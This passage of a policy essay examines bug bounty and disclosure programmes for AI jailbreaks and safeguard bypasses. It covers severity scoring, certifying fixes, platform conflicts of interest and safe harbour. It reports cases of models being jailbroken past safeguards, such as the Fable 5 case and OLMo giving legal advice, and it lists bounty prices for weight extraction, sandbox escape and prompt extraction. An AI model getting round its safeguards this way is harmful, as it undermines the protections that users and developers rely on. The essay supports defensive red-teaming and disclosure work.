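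A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets an overall score of zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anyone rating a report on this scale therefore needs to know what other models and tools can currently do.

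Anthropic can raise the calculated score but not lower it. It can raise the score, for example, when an output is so dangerous that it matters even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. This partly answers the objection to reproduction thresholds, but only for reports that pass the reproduction check and reach the severity rating.

Programmes also measure universality differently. For its GPT-5 prize, OpenAI required one prompt that answered all ten questions, so Mara's seven would have earned at most a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion. 0DIN would give her partial credit through RT. In its 2025 public challenge, Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them with different jailbreaks. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four winning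 teams shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and two used several individual jailbreaks. The borderline category suggests that applying a fixed set of questions still requires judgement.

Disagreement about severity can have large consequences. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality. The controls lasted until 30 June.

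According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak would score very low on Anthropic's scale. But Anthropic did the testing and had a strong interest in the result. It began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners only after the dispute had started. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, recommended that the US government collect reports of jailbreak incidents centrally and assess their severity itself. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

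### Hand-over and reward

After the platform reproduces and rates Mara's report, it passes the report to the developer. How much of the checking the developer repeats depends on how much it trusts the platform. At the software company GitLab, for example, HackerOne's team validates reports first and the company usually trusts the result, according to *HackerOne Process* in its staff handbook. GitLab's staff may check again if the flaw could have further effects or if they can't settle its severity without more investigation. Both conditions are likely with a jailbreak, so a developer of AI models may repeat much of the platform's work.

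The developer then sets the reward, and a severity score doesn't oblige it to pay a particular amount. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that are consistently reproducible. According to the Forum post, the programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities by the time the post was written, and the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post gives robust products as the most likely explanation, but also raises the possibility that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because OpenAI doesn't publish accepted and rejected reports along with its reasons.

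### Why "fixed" is hard to certify

Suppose the developer tells the platform it has fixed Mara's jailbreak. The platform tries her prompt ten times, and it fails every time. That is weak evidence of a fix, because a prompt that still works 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%, the platform would need about 299 failures in a row.

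Even 299 failures would be evidence only about Mara's exact prompt. The developer may have retrained the model or added a filter that reacts to the words "museum catalogue", and either can look like a repair from outside. The platform should therefore also test paraphrases, Tom's version, and ordinary questions about museums, which a filter might now block.

Anthropic faced this trade-off with Fable 5. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said the answers that still got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether the flaw was "fixed" therefore depends heavily on how useful those answers are.

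CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has noted that flaws a model learns from data are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary bugs. The same is true of safeguards that developers train on examples. CNAS argued that better data improves the boundary between what such a safeguard allows and blocks, but that attackers can still find ways through. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

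A more honest certificate for Mara's report would give the model version, the date, the prompts tried and the number of successes. For example, it might record no successes in 300 trials without claiming that the flaw was permanently fixed. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* similarly recommends that public notices give the remaining success rate and warn that the flaw may return in a later version.

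Publication usually requires the developer's consent, and Mara may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The platform needs to know whether she has already posted the jailbreak online, because that makes a fix more urgent. Longpre and colleagues found that only CERT/CC and Google asked about this on their forms. Even a published flaw may not enter the CVE list. According to *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid bounties for flaws in AI agents in 2025 and chose not to file CVE entries for several of them.

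### The UK proposal for safeguard bypasses

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed adapting this process to attacks on AI safeguards, such as jailbreaks, in AISI's 2025 blog post *From bugs to bypasses*. The post distinguishes Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which pay finders, from Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the proposal drew on the NCSC's disclosure toolkit and on AISI's experience as a judge in the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest to attack AI agents.

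Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarised the main recommendations. A programme should have a clear scope, so that finders know what counts as success. The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before it opens the programme. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them. If Mara could attach her conversation's ID, the developer could find the model version and logs without asking her.

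The NCSC and AISI also warned that triage could be costly and that running a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Developers need mature security processes first, or they may mishandle the reports they receive. The proposal left several hard questions open, including how to repair weak safeguards, how to handle attacks that work on several developers' models, and how to rate a bypass without knowing where the model will be used.

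Intigriti, another bounty platform, answered two of the open questions, on how public a programme should be and how to reward finders. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) described a range from public to invitation-only programmes. A developer can use public programmes with a narrow scope to find skilled people, then invite them to private ones. This resembles the hybrid that the NCSC and AISI had suggested, in which anyone can take part but trusted testers get extra access.

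Parsons recommended offering extra rewards for safeguard bypasses and worst-case outcomes, and promptly explaining decisions about validity and severity. He acknowledged that skill at bypassing safeguards does not yet have an established market price. Intigriti's enthusiasm for such programmes is unsurprising because it sells them, but publishing reasons for decisions would require some effort from the company and its customers.

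According to YesWeHack's article, its staff rate a flaw's severity based on the customer's own deployment and the threats it faces, because a prompt injection that produces an off-topic reply deserves a much lower rating than one that makes an agent steal data with its tools. This works for a company with one chatbot, but the developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of business customers, each of whom connects the model to different tools, so the same flaw could be trivial for one customer and critical for another.

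## Which conflicts of interest does an intermediary remove?

If the developer accepts Mara's museum-catalogue jailbreak, it owes her money, has to work on a fix, and may have to admit publicly that its safeguards failed. It can avoid all this by rejecting her report. It may still accept, because it would rather hear about flaws from finders than from attackers, and finders stop reporting to companies that treat them badly. But when a developer rejects a report, an outsider usually can't tell whether it judged the report honestly or wanted to avoid the consequences of accepting it.

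An intermediary removes this conflict of interest only where it takes a decision out of the developer's hands. Developers have a stake in at least six decisions:

| Decision | The developer's stake | Who takes it over | Who leaves it with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in scope | A narrow scope saves money and keeps out embarrassing reports | Independent buyer, coordinator | Hosted platform, routing service, independent judge |
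| Whether a report is valid | A valid report calls for a repair | Independent judge; buyer and coordinator for their own purposes | Hosted platform, routing service |
| How severe the flaw is | A severe flaw costs more and looks worse | Independent buyer, independent judge | Hosted platform, routing service, coordinator |
| What the report earns | The reward comes out of the developer's budget | Independent buyer; independent judge, if its rulings bind | Hosted platform (coordinators and routing services pay nothing) |
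| When to publish | Delay protects the developer's reputation as well as its users | Coordinator; independent buyer, if its terms set a deadline | Hosted platform, routing service, usually the independent judge |
| Whether to ban or sue the finder | A ban can silence a critic | Nobody, unless the developer agrees in advance to outside review | All five |

An independent buyer can pay Mara for a jailbreak that the developer's own programme excludes. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 8 of the 11 policies that took a position on jailbreaks excluded them. The purchase doesn't oblige the developer to agree that there is a flaw or to fix it, and coordinators can't oblige it to either. DeepSeek could dismiss Kuszmar's second method as a traditional jailbreak, but it couldn't stop CERT/CC from including the method in its public notes.

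According to the table, a hosted platform takes over none of the six decisions. This is a strong claim about the intermediary AI developers use most, so it needs checking against what finders report and what the platforms' rules allow.

### What finders complained about before AI

Disputes over bounties predate AI bounties. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, studied people who look for bugs in ordinary software. In 2019, 56 hunters listed what attracted them to the work and what made it hard. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated the resulting 54 factors, and the researchers interviewed 24 people from the two groups. They recruited most of the second group from hunters with public reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020, so the results are dated and don't cover jailbreaks.

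The researchers converted the ratings into a "worth" π for each factor. The chance that a hunter considers factor j more important than factor k is then

π_j ÷ (π_j + π_k)

Poor responsiveness was the biggest challenge, with a worth of 0.130. Dissatisfaction with the response came next at 0.120, for example when a company downgraded a bug's severity and paid less than the hunter expected. Restrictions on publishing had a worth of 0.041. The chance that a hunter found unsatisfactory responses a bigger challenge than publishing restrictions was therefore 0.120 ÷ (0.120 + 0.041), or about 75%.

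Slow replies are mostly a staffing problem, which a platform can help with by supplying staff. Disagreements about a company's assessment of a report are closer to a conflict of interest. Of the 24 interviewees, 16 recalled such a disagreement. Eight blamed misunderstandings, and five suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One described a recurring pattern in which the company asks for more information, fixes the bug, lowers its severity rating and stops answering. These accounts come from only one side, and nine interviewees said hunters were partly to blame for poor communication, for instance because their reports were unclear.

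Hunters had mixed feelings about platforms as a remedy. They rated triage as the platforms' least useful feature, although five interviewees had good experiences with it. Eight interviewees spoke negatively about mediation and five spoke positively. Four thought platforms favoured the companies that pay them. Disputes between hunters and companies can also harm security. Two hunters said they might not report a bug if they expected an argument about scope, and another said exploiting bugs becomes more tempting after a frustrating dispute. The study probably understates the problem, because people who had given up on bounties were unlikely to take part.

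### Who has the last word on a platform?

Under HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* rules, a finder can ask for help if a company's decision conflicts with broad industry standards or breaks a promise on the company's programme page. For example, the company might remove a website from the scope after receiving a report about it, or pay less than the stated minimum without explanation. HackerOne then asks the company to try to resolve the dispute within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne can raise the matter with more senior people and try to help the two sides agree, but the rules give it no power to impose a result.

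Other platforms also leave the final decision to their customers. Intigriti lets the company decide the final severity rating. Under Cantina's *Mediation Process for Bounties*, the platform's staff write a neutral assessment, and the client then has the final say on payment. Under Immunefi's *Mediation* policy, the platform's recommendations are non-binding, and a project has to pay for a bug only if it chooses to fix it.

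However, platforms have some influence over companies that break their own rules. Immunefi prohibits projects from paying the high-severity rate for a critical bug, and it may remove projects that do. Intigriti may suspend a company that loses more than five mediation claims in a year.

HackerOne can also pay finders itself, from its Make It Right Fund. HackerOne's *(Best) Practice Makes Perfect* describes one case in which the company corrected the status of a report, removed a note that wrongly accused the finder of unsafe testing, and paid the finder $1,500. The fund resembles a suggestion by Akgul and colleagues that platforms insure finders against companies that reject the outcome of mediation. But HackerOne decides who gets the money, and finders have no right to it.

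Evans of HackerOne told TechTarget that the platform had sided with hackers in 74% of valid mediation requests in 2021. This suggests HackerOne doesn't simply defend its customers. But the figure leaves out requests HackerOne considered invalid, and a ruling in a hacker's favour doesn't guarantee that the company pays.

The software company GitLab is a partial exception to the rule that customers decide. It refers disputes about triage to HackerOne and tells finders who write to it directly that it can't override HackerOne's decisions, according to GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*. GitLab has thus delegated much of the power to reject reports, but its staff still check the severity of accepted ones and propose the bounty.

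Mediation will probably help finders less with jailbreaks than with ordinary bugs. A finder can't easily show that a severity rating breaks industry standards, because the industry has no agreed standard for rating jailbreaks. She also can't point to a broken promise if the developer promised very little, and Anthropic and OpenAI both leave decisions to their own discretion. HackerOne accepts mediation requests only from finders with a positive "signal", a score based on the quality of their earlier reports, so an AI researcher who is new to the platform may not qualify.

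The claim that hosted platforms mostly administer the developer's decisions is therefore fairly accurate. Platforms can hold a developer to specific written promises, such as a minimum reward or a list of accepted flaws, but they rarely protect a finder from rules that were narrow or vague from the start.

### The OLMo bounty at DEF CON

The flaw bounty at DEF CON in August 2024 came closest to testing another arrangement, in which a panel judges reports in public and finders can argue with the panel in person. Over two days, the judges reviewed 200 reports and paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

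In *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a guide from the event's host, AI Village, the judges from the Allen Institute and its safety partner called themselves the "Vendor Panel" and said they would act as a company deciding what to do about reported flaws. The security start-up Dreadnode supplied the interface for questioning the model, and Bugcrowd passed messages between participants and judges. So the developer and its partner still made the decisions, and the hosted platform again handled the administration.

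Participants had to show that OLMo violated its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it should perform. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims the model could not meet. The card described OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, and WildGuard, the separate filter, as a way to prevent harmful ones. The judges asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. The previous year's event had rewarded single examples of bad behaviour, but this time, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

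Few participants were used to building that kind of case, and the judges changed the rules during the event. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* records that after half a day, the judges raised the reward for showing that the card needed a change from $50 to $500, added the $50 tier for single prompts, and judged the existing reports again.

McGregor and colleagues followed one participant, a security engineer, through these changes. At first, the panel refused his single-prompt jailbreaks, which frustrated him. He then earned some money from the $50 tier, but was frustrated again when the panel closed it to jailbreaks that evening. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the greatest body of work, and left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues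 believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that bounties focus on systematic flaws but offer limited recognition for single examples.

Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card's broad claims implied that OLMo could give legal advice, and showed that it readily did so, sometimes with invented or incorrect content. A separate document had already ruled out this use, but the participants had not seen it. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice.

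The policy researcher's case shows how a developer can resolve a flaw by promising less. The new card warned responsible users, which could prevent some harm, but it did not stop the model from giving legal advice. A commercial developer could find this remedy attractive because it costs almost nothing. An independent judge would therefore need to decide both whether the flaw exists and whether changing the documentation is enough.

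The event showed that a panel can handle a few hundred reports about a language model if it has enough experts and time. The judges checked each report in stages, starting with the checks that took the least effort, and sent most back at the first stage. They consulted specialists, including legal experts, and in effect ran a help desk for participants. McGregor and colleagues suggested publishing successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones, so that finders could see what the judges accept. Publication would also let outsiders check whether the judges were consistent.

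The event provides much weaker evidence about conflicts of interest. The Allen Institute is a non-profit with an unusually open model, the prize pool was small, and the organisers had invited people to prove the card wrong. A company with paying customers might not have raised its rewards tenfold on the first day. No one compared the panel with an outside one either. A better test would give the same reports to the developer's judges and to independent judges, then compare which reports each group accepted and how much each would have paid. The organisers of a future event that keeps logs like those from DEF CON could run this comparison.

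### Levermore's proposal

In a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Patrick Levermore proposed a bounty that the AI developer would have no part in judging. An outside evaluator, such as ARC Evals (now called METR), which tests whether models have dangerous capabilities, would define dangerous behaviours and pay anyone who could get a publicly available model to show one. The bounty would cover behaviours that the evaluator considered dangerous but had not yet been able to demonstrate.

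Levermore suggested rewards of between $1,000 and $1 million, though he expected nobody to win the top prizes. He estimated that a trial would take four months of staff time and cost about $500,000 in prizes. The evaluator would publish submissions by default if it considered them safe to publish. Under this arrangement, the developer would no longer make decisions about scope, validity, severity, reward or publication.

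It would also depend on criteria precise enough for finders to predict whether they would be paid. Organisers of other AI prizes had told Levermore that subjective judging puts off established researchers. But precise criteria are difficult to write, and bad ones would fail to attract good finders or produce useful results. He also worried that running such a bounty without a developer's consent could damage relations with that developer. He therefore wanted the organiser to seek cooperation first and go ahead alone only if the developer refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns.

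One of Levermore's main worries was that private bounties could buy silence. In early 2023, people posted strange and hostile conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney online. One person he consulted argued that this did very little harm and made policymakers more interested in AI risk. If a bounty requires secrecy, people who would have published such examples may sell them to the developer instead. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022 received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits, but OpenAI had not released the entries when Levermore wrote. In ordinary security, Uber's bounty payment to hackers who had taken its users' data was also partly for their silence.

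Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a working recipe for a weapon shouldn't go online. Levermore proposed that judges publish submissions by default and publicly justify any decision to withhold them. He also pointed out that results from audits and hired testers are probably even more likely than bounty results to stay private, because the developer has a contract with everyone involved.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen private jailbreak programmes with non-disclosure agreements. Their fixed lists of questions give finders fairly precise criteria, but the developers write the lists themselves. Mozilla's 0DIN is closer to Levermore's design because it pays for flaws in several developers' models, but it is a general buyer, not a safety evaluator that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Gray Swan contest also had an outside judge, the AI Security Institute.

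Another version of the proposal could reduce the conflict even when a developer runs the programme. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI suggested that finders first describe what they think they can demonstrate. The organiser would then promise a specific reward for success. If Mara proposed to show that museum texts defeat the chatbot's safeguards, the developer would have to set the reward before it knew how embarrassing the result was. It could still reject proposals it didn't like, but it couldn't lower the reward afterwards.

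### Safe harbour

Even a generous outside judge can do little for a finder who has lost her account. People can test ordinary software on their own computers, but they usually need the developer's permission to use a closed AI model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. One was an artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing pictures. The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Of the seven companies the paper compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a process for appealing such penalties.

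Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the rules for disclosure. It would cover claims under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Both would cover any behaviour the developer's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks, whereas existing promises mostly covered traditional security research.

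The most important condition was that the developer must not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that power in their policies at the time. A developer with this power can withdraw protection from the researchers it finds most inconvenient, and researchers who know this may avoid sensitive subjects.

The proposal gave intermediaries two roles. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, give them access through its own account, and take responsibility for any misuse of the model. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Alternatively, an independent body could review appeals after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that developers could undermine the first option by choosing only a few partners or excluding those that criticize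 them.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. In early 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne launched a standard promise for AI research in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide lists probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safety measures among the covered activities, and cites a 2025 paper that also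 called for a disclosure coordination centre.

HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for ordinary software by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Once they have opted in, they have to ask HackerOne to switch it off. The guide adds that a company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, the guide says they should look to best practices and standards, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the matter if they still disagree. Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne still leaves Anthropic to judge whether research was in good faith.

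Adopting the safe harbour also leaves a programme's scope unchanged. A company can therefore welcome research on jailbreaks without paying for them.

The promise is also limited to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose a travel agency builds a chatbot on another company's model. The agency can authorise Mara to test its chatbot, but it can't promise that the model's developer won't close her account or sue her. To test her jailbreak on five developers' models, she needs permission from all five. The finders with the most valuable information about transferable flaws may thus have the least complete protection.

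A company also cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. HackerOne's Ilona Cohen told CyberScoop that the AI framework builds on that policy. However, Longpre and colleagues noted that generating certain kinds of content can be a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose. They recommended that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbours.

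### Why developers want to decide for themselves

The best reason for developers to keep some decisions in-house is that they know the system. At DEF CON, a panel without access to the system might have blamed OLMo for failures caused by the faulty WildGuard setting. McGregor and colleagues also found that judges may need expertise in law, medicine or a particular culture, which an intermediary may not have.

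This is a reason to give an outside judge the developer's evidence, but the developer doesn't have to make the ruling. The appeal panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed would work this way. Such a panel would be slower and more expensive than a decision by the developer's staff, so it makes most sense for disputed reports with a lot at stake.

Developers also want to limit who sees a working jailbreak, an unreleased model or details of its safeguards. Levermore thought that developers would be extremely unlikely to let an independent organisation control a bounty that gave finders more than ordinary public access, and that deeper access increased the risk of leaks. A developer can run such a programme itself and test a model before release, when fixing a flaw does the most good. But the need for secrecy mainly justifies withholding dangerous details, and is a poor reason to withhold the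 number of reports received, the share accepted, or a general explanation of why reports were rejected.

Legal responsibility is harder to share. The developer has to protect its users' data and prevent misuse, and under HackerOne's guide each company is wholly responsible for its programme's rules. If an outside panel ordered a developer to restore the account of someone who turned out to be a criminal, the developer would probably be blamed. The scheme in which universities answer for the researchers they approve addresses this by giving the universities some of the responsibility along with the decision.

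These arguments are strongest for repairs and access to accounts, where the developer has to act and bears the consequences, and much weaker for rewards. Once someone has settled how severe a flaw is, neither secrecy nor legal duty requires the developer to decide what the finder earns. A developer could pay a fixed sum into a prize fund and let an outside panel distribute it. Any unspent money would have to stay in the fund for the next round, because otherwise the developer would still save money whenever the panel rejected a report.

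## Who pays the intermediary, and what new conflicts does that create?

An intermediary needs money, and whoever provides it gains some influence over the decisions that the developer no longer makes alone. The money can come from developers, governments, donors or customers who buy early protection.

### Fees from the developer

HackerOne lists a price of $500,000 for 12 months on the software marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Clients pay an extra fee if rewards exceed the amount they committed to. Large clients probably negotiate their own terms.

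The platform gains nothing directly when a client on a subscription like this rejects a report, but it may feel pressure to side with the client so that the client renews. Suppose Mara claims $10,000 for her jailbreak and the developer refuses to pay. At the subscription's list price, losing the developer would cost the platform as much as 50 such rewards, whereas Mara is one of many finders.

A platform can't neglect finders altogether, because it has nothing to sell without them. But each finder has little bargaining power, and some clients are very large. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said HackerOne works with close to 20% of the Fortune 500 and almost 40% of the top 50. She didn't say how much of its income comes from its largest clients. A platform that specialised in flaws in the most advanced AI models would depend on a handful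 of clients, because only a few companies develop those models.

HackerOne hosts Anthropic's bounties, and its AI assistant, Hai, uses Anthropic's Claude, according to Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*. If a finder asks HackerOne to mediate a dispute with Anthropic, Anthropic is therefore both a client and a supplier of the mediator. There is no evidence that this has affected a case, but a finder who loses a dispute has no way to check whether it did.

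### Paying for silence

Clients also pay platforms for confidentiality. In *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, Schneier (2020) quoted an investigation by the magazine CSO that found platforms' non-disclosure agreements prohibited finders from even mentioning that a private programme existed. Leitschuh, who had found a flaw in the video-call software Zoom, complained that platforms didn't hold companies to a 90-day deadline for publication. Schneier also noted that experts, including HackerOne's former chief policy officer Katie Moussouris, called the result a "perversion" of disclosure.

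In Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, Moussouris still says that companies fix the faults the public can see, but put off fixing others or use non-disclosure agreements to keep them secret. *The Disclosure Gap*, by the anonymous blogger binreaper (2026), compares the rules of HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti, YesWeHack and Zerocopter and concludes that most platforms let a company suppress a report indefinitely. An anonymous blog is weak evidence, but Anthropic's open-ended confirmation rule fits the description.

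In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier (2025) argued that private reporting is a good idea only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. A finder who signs a non-disclosure agreement before testing gives up that threat. One reader of his post added that finders under such agreements can't compare notes, so they can't tell whether a platform is honest when it closes a report as a duplicate or as out of scope. Companies still have a good reason to want secrecy until a flaw is fixed, and some might never open a programme without it.

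A platform could impose a publication deadline on all its clients. But if only one platform did this, companies that dislike deadlines could move to a competitor.

### The Uber case

Uber's response to a 2016 data breach is an extreme example of a company using a bounty programme to buy silence. In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, the appeal judge McKeown (2025) began her account with an earlier breach. In 2014, a hacker found a key to Uber's data storage in code publicly visible on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and used it to download information about tens of thousands of drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into Uber's data security. Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and testified to the FTC about how the company encrypted its data.

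In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account and found the same kind of key. They downloaded unencrypted data that included the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The breach affected 57 million people in all, according to iTnews' *Uber hacker is a 20 yr-old Florida man* (2017).

Uber did not tell the FTC. Sullivan and other staff tracked down the hackers and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. It described the theft as research under Uber's bounty programme and did not mention that they had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000 in return for their signatures and a promise to delete the data. The hackers first signed with pseudonyms, then again with their real names after Uber investigated further.

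The payment was far outside the programme's normal rules. At the appeal hearing, a prosecutor said that Sullivan had to make the programme private and raise its maximum reward from $10,000 to $100,000, Courthouse News reported. One judge noted that the original rules prohibited using information found with an AWS key. Sullivan's lawyer answered that Uber was free to change its own programme, even afterwards, and that bug bounties had no "purity test".

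Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in 2017. Sullivan told him about the incident but falsely said the hackers had not downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. One of the hackers, Vasile Mereacre, pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing a felony he knew about). An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025.

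Sullivan had argued that the agreement authorised the hackers' access retroactively, so there was no felony to conceal. The court rejected this because access must be authorised when it happens. McKeown added that allowing retroactive changes would endanger honest finders, since a company could withdraw their permission after the fact. It could also encourage thieves to steal data, demand a ransom, and insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to protect them. The court left open whether a bounty programme can authorise access in advance.

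HackerOne hosted the programme and processed the payment. According to The Hacker News (2017), it had no part in deciding rewards but collected a tax form identifying the recipient before paying. It was therefore in a position to know who was paid and how much. The court's opinion gives no sign that HackerOne's staff knew about the stolen data.

The payment was ten times the programme's previous maximum, which alone could have prompted questions. HackerOne could have held the money until Uber provided the original report and confirmed that the recipients had not taken any data. It could also have insisted on the rules that applied on the day of the access. Uber's staff might have lied to HackerOne, as they did in the agreement, but they would have been lying to another company and leaving a record of it.

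HackerOne had little commercial reason to question the payment, since its client wanted to pay. Misprision also requires knowledge of the felony, so a platform may be legally safer if it knows less. A fixed rule would work better than case-by-case suspicion, such as refusing any payment above the published maximum until someone outside the client's security team approves it. Uber's general counsel, whom Sullivan never informed, would have been an obvious choice. According to eWeek, Uber's John Flynn later told a Senate hearing that a bounty programme is not an appropriate way to deal with intruders who try to extort money.

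### Products built on finders' work

Platforms also sell automated testing, which may compete with the finders who supply their reports. In early 2026, HackerOne launched a service that combines AI agents with human experts to look for weaknesses in clients' systems. Finders asked whether it had trained the agents on their reports. According to SC Media, Sprague replied that HackerOne does not train generative AI models, itself or through other companies, on finders' submissions or clients' confidential data. She said its AI was meant to speed up valid reports and rewards, not to replace finders. Intigriti and Bugcrowd also said they don't train AI models on finders' data.

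HackerOne later specified that its AI suppliers, AWS and Anthropic, may not keep the data or train on it either (Singh and Prins, 2026, *Responsible AI at HackerOne*). This matters for AI flaws because Amazon, which owns AWS, and Anthropic both develop models. Without such a promise, a report about one developer's model could be used to improve a competitor's.

The promise covers confidential data and the training of generative models, but a company can profit from reports in other ways. HackerOne's agents can use a report as context for a task without being trained on it, and its software analyses patterns across a client's reports to suggest broader fixes. IT Brief UK reported that the company also built its prompt injection testing service on its experience with clients including Anthropic and IBM. Security companies normally learn from experience, but finders provided some of that experience,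 and the promise doesn't entitle them to a share of the resulting income.

Independent buyers have this conflict too. Finders who sell to Mozilla's 0DIN let Mozilla use all their submissions, under terms that 0DIN updated on 2 October 2026. Those terms contain no promise about AI training.

### Selling protection before the fix

In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed a $15,000 reward for extracting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. It listed $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading content in what a model reads or produces, $2,500 for escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code, and $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak. It also listed $100 for revealing a system prompt, but 0DIN marked that category as not applicable for every model on its list.

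These prices are low compared with the $35,000 Anthropic offers for a universal jailbreak. 0DIN also has its own exclusions, such as jailbreaks of Claude models that only produce help with illicit substances.

A finder can first send 0DIN a summary and a list of affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the report is in scope and gives a likely price range, and the finder decides whether to reveal the details. 0DIN tries to validate a report within two weeks. It contacts the developer only after agreeing a contract with the finder, so it may know about a serious flaw for weeks before the developer does. If the finder turns down the offer, the terms don't require 0DIN to tell the developer.

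Mozilla's page for 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program* advertises "real-time" intelligence on emerging threats and ways to mitigate them, but 0DIN's terms set no rule about what its customers may receive or whether they may receive it before the developer does.

The Zero Day Initiative is much more explicit about what it sells. Under its *Disclosure Policy*, its owner, Trend Micro, may send customers filters that block attempts to exploit a flaw when it notifies the software maker. According to the initiative's *FAQs*, customers receive only a vague description of the flaw, and Trend Micro encrypts the filters to prevent anyone from working out the flaw from them. The initiative also promises never to resell a flaw or use it for an attack.

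| | 0DIN | Zero Day Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Published tiers up to $15,000 | An individual offer, plus up to 25% for regular sellers |
| What the developer receives | An overview, then the full report if it wants it | The full technical details |
| What customers receive | "Real-time" intelligence, with no published rule on timing | Filters, possibly on the day the developer hears |
| Normal deadline for a fix | 120 days for applications, none for models | 120 days |
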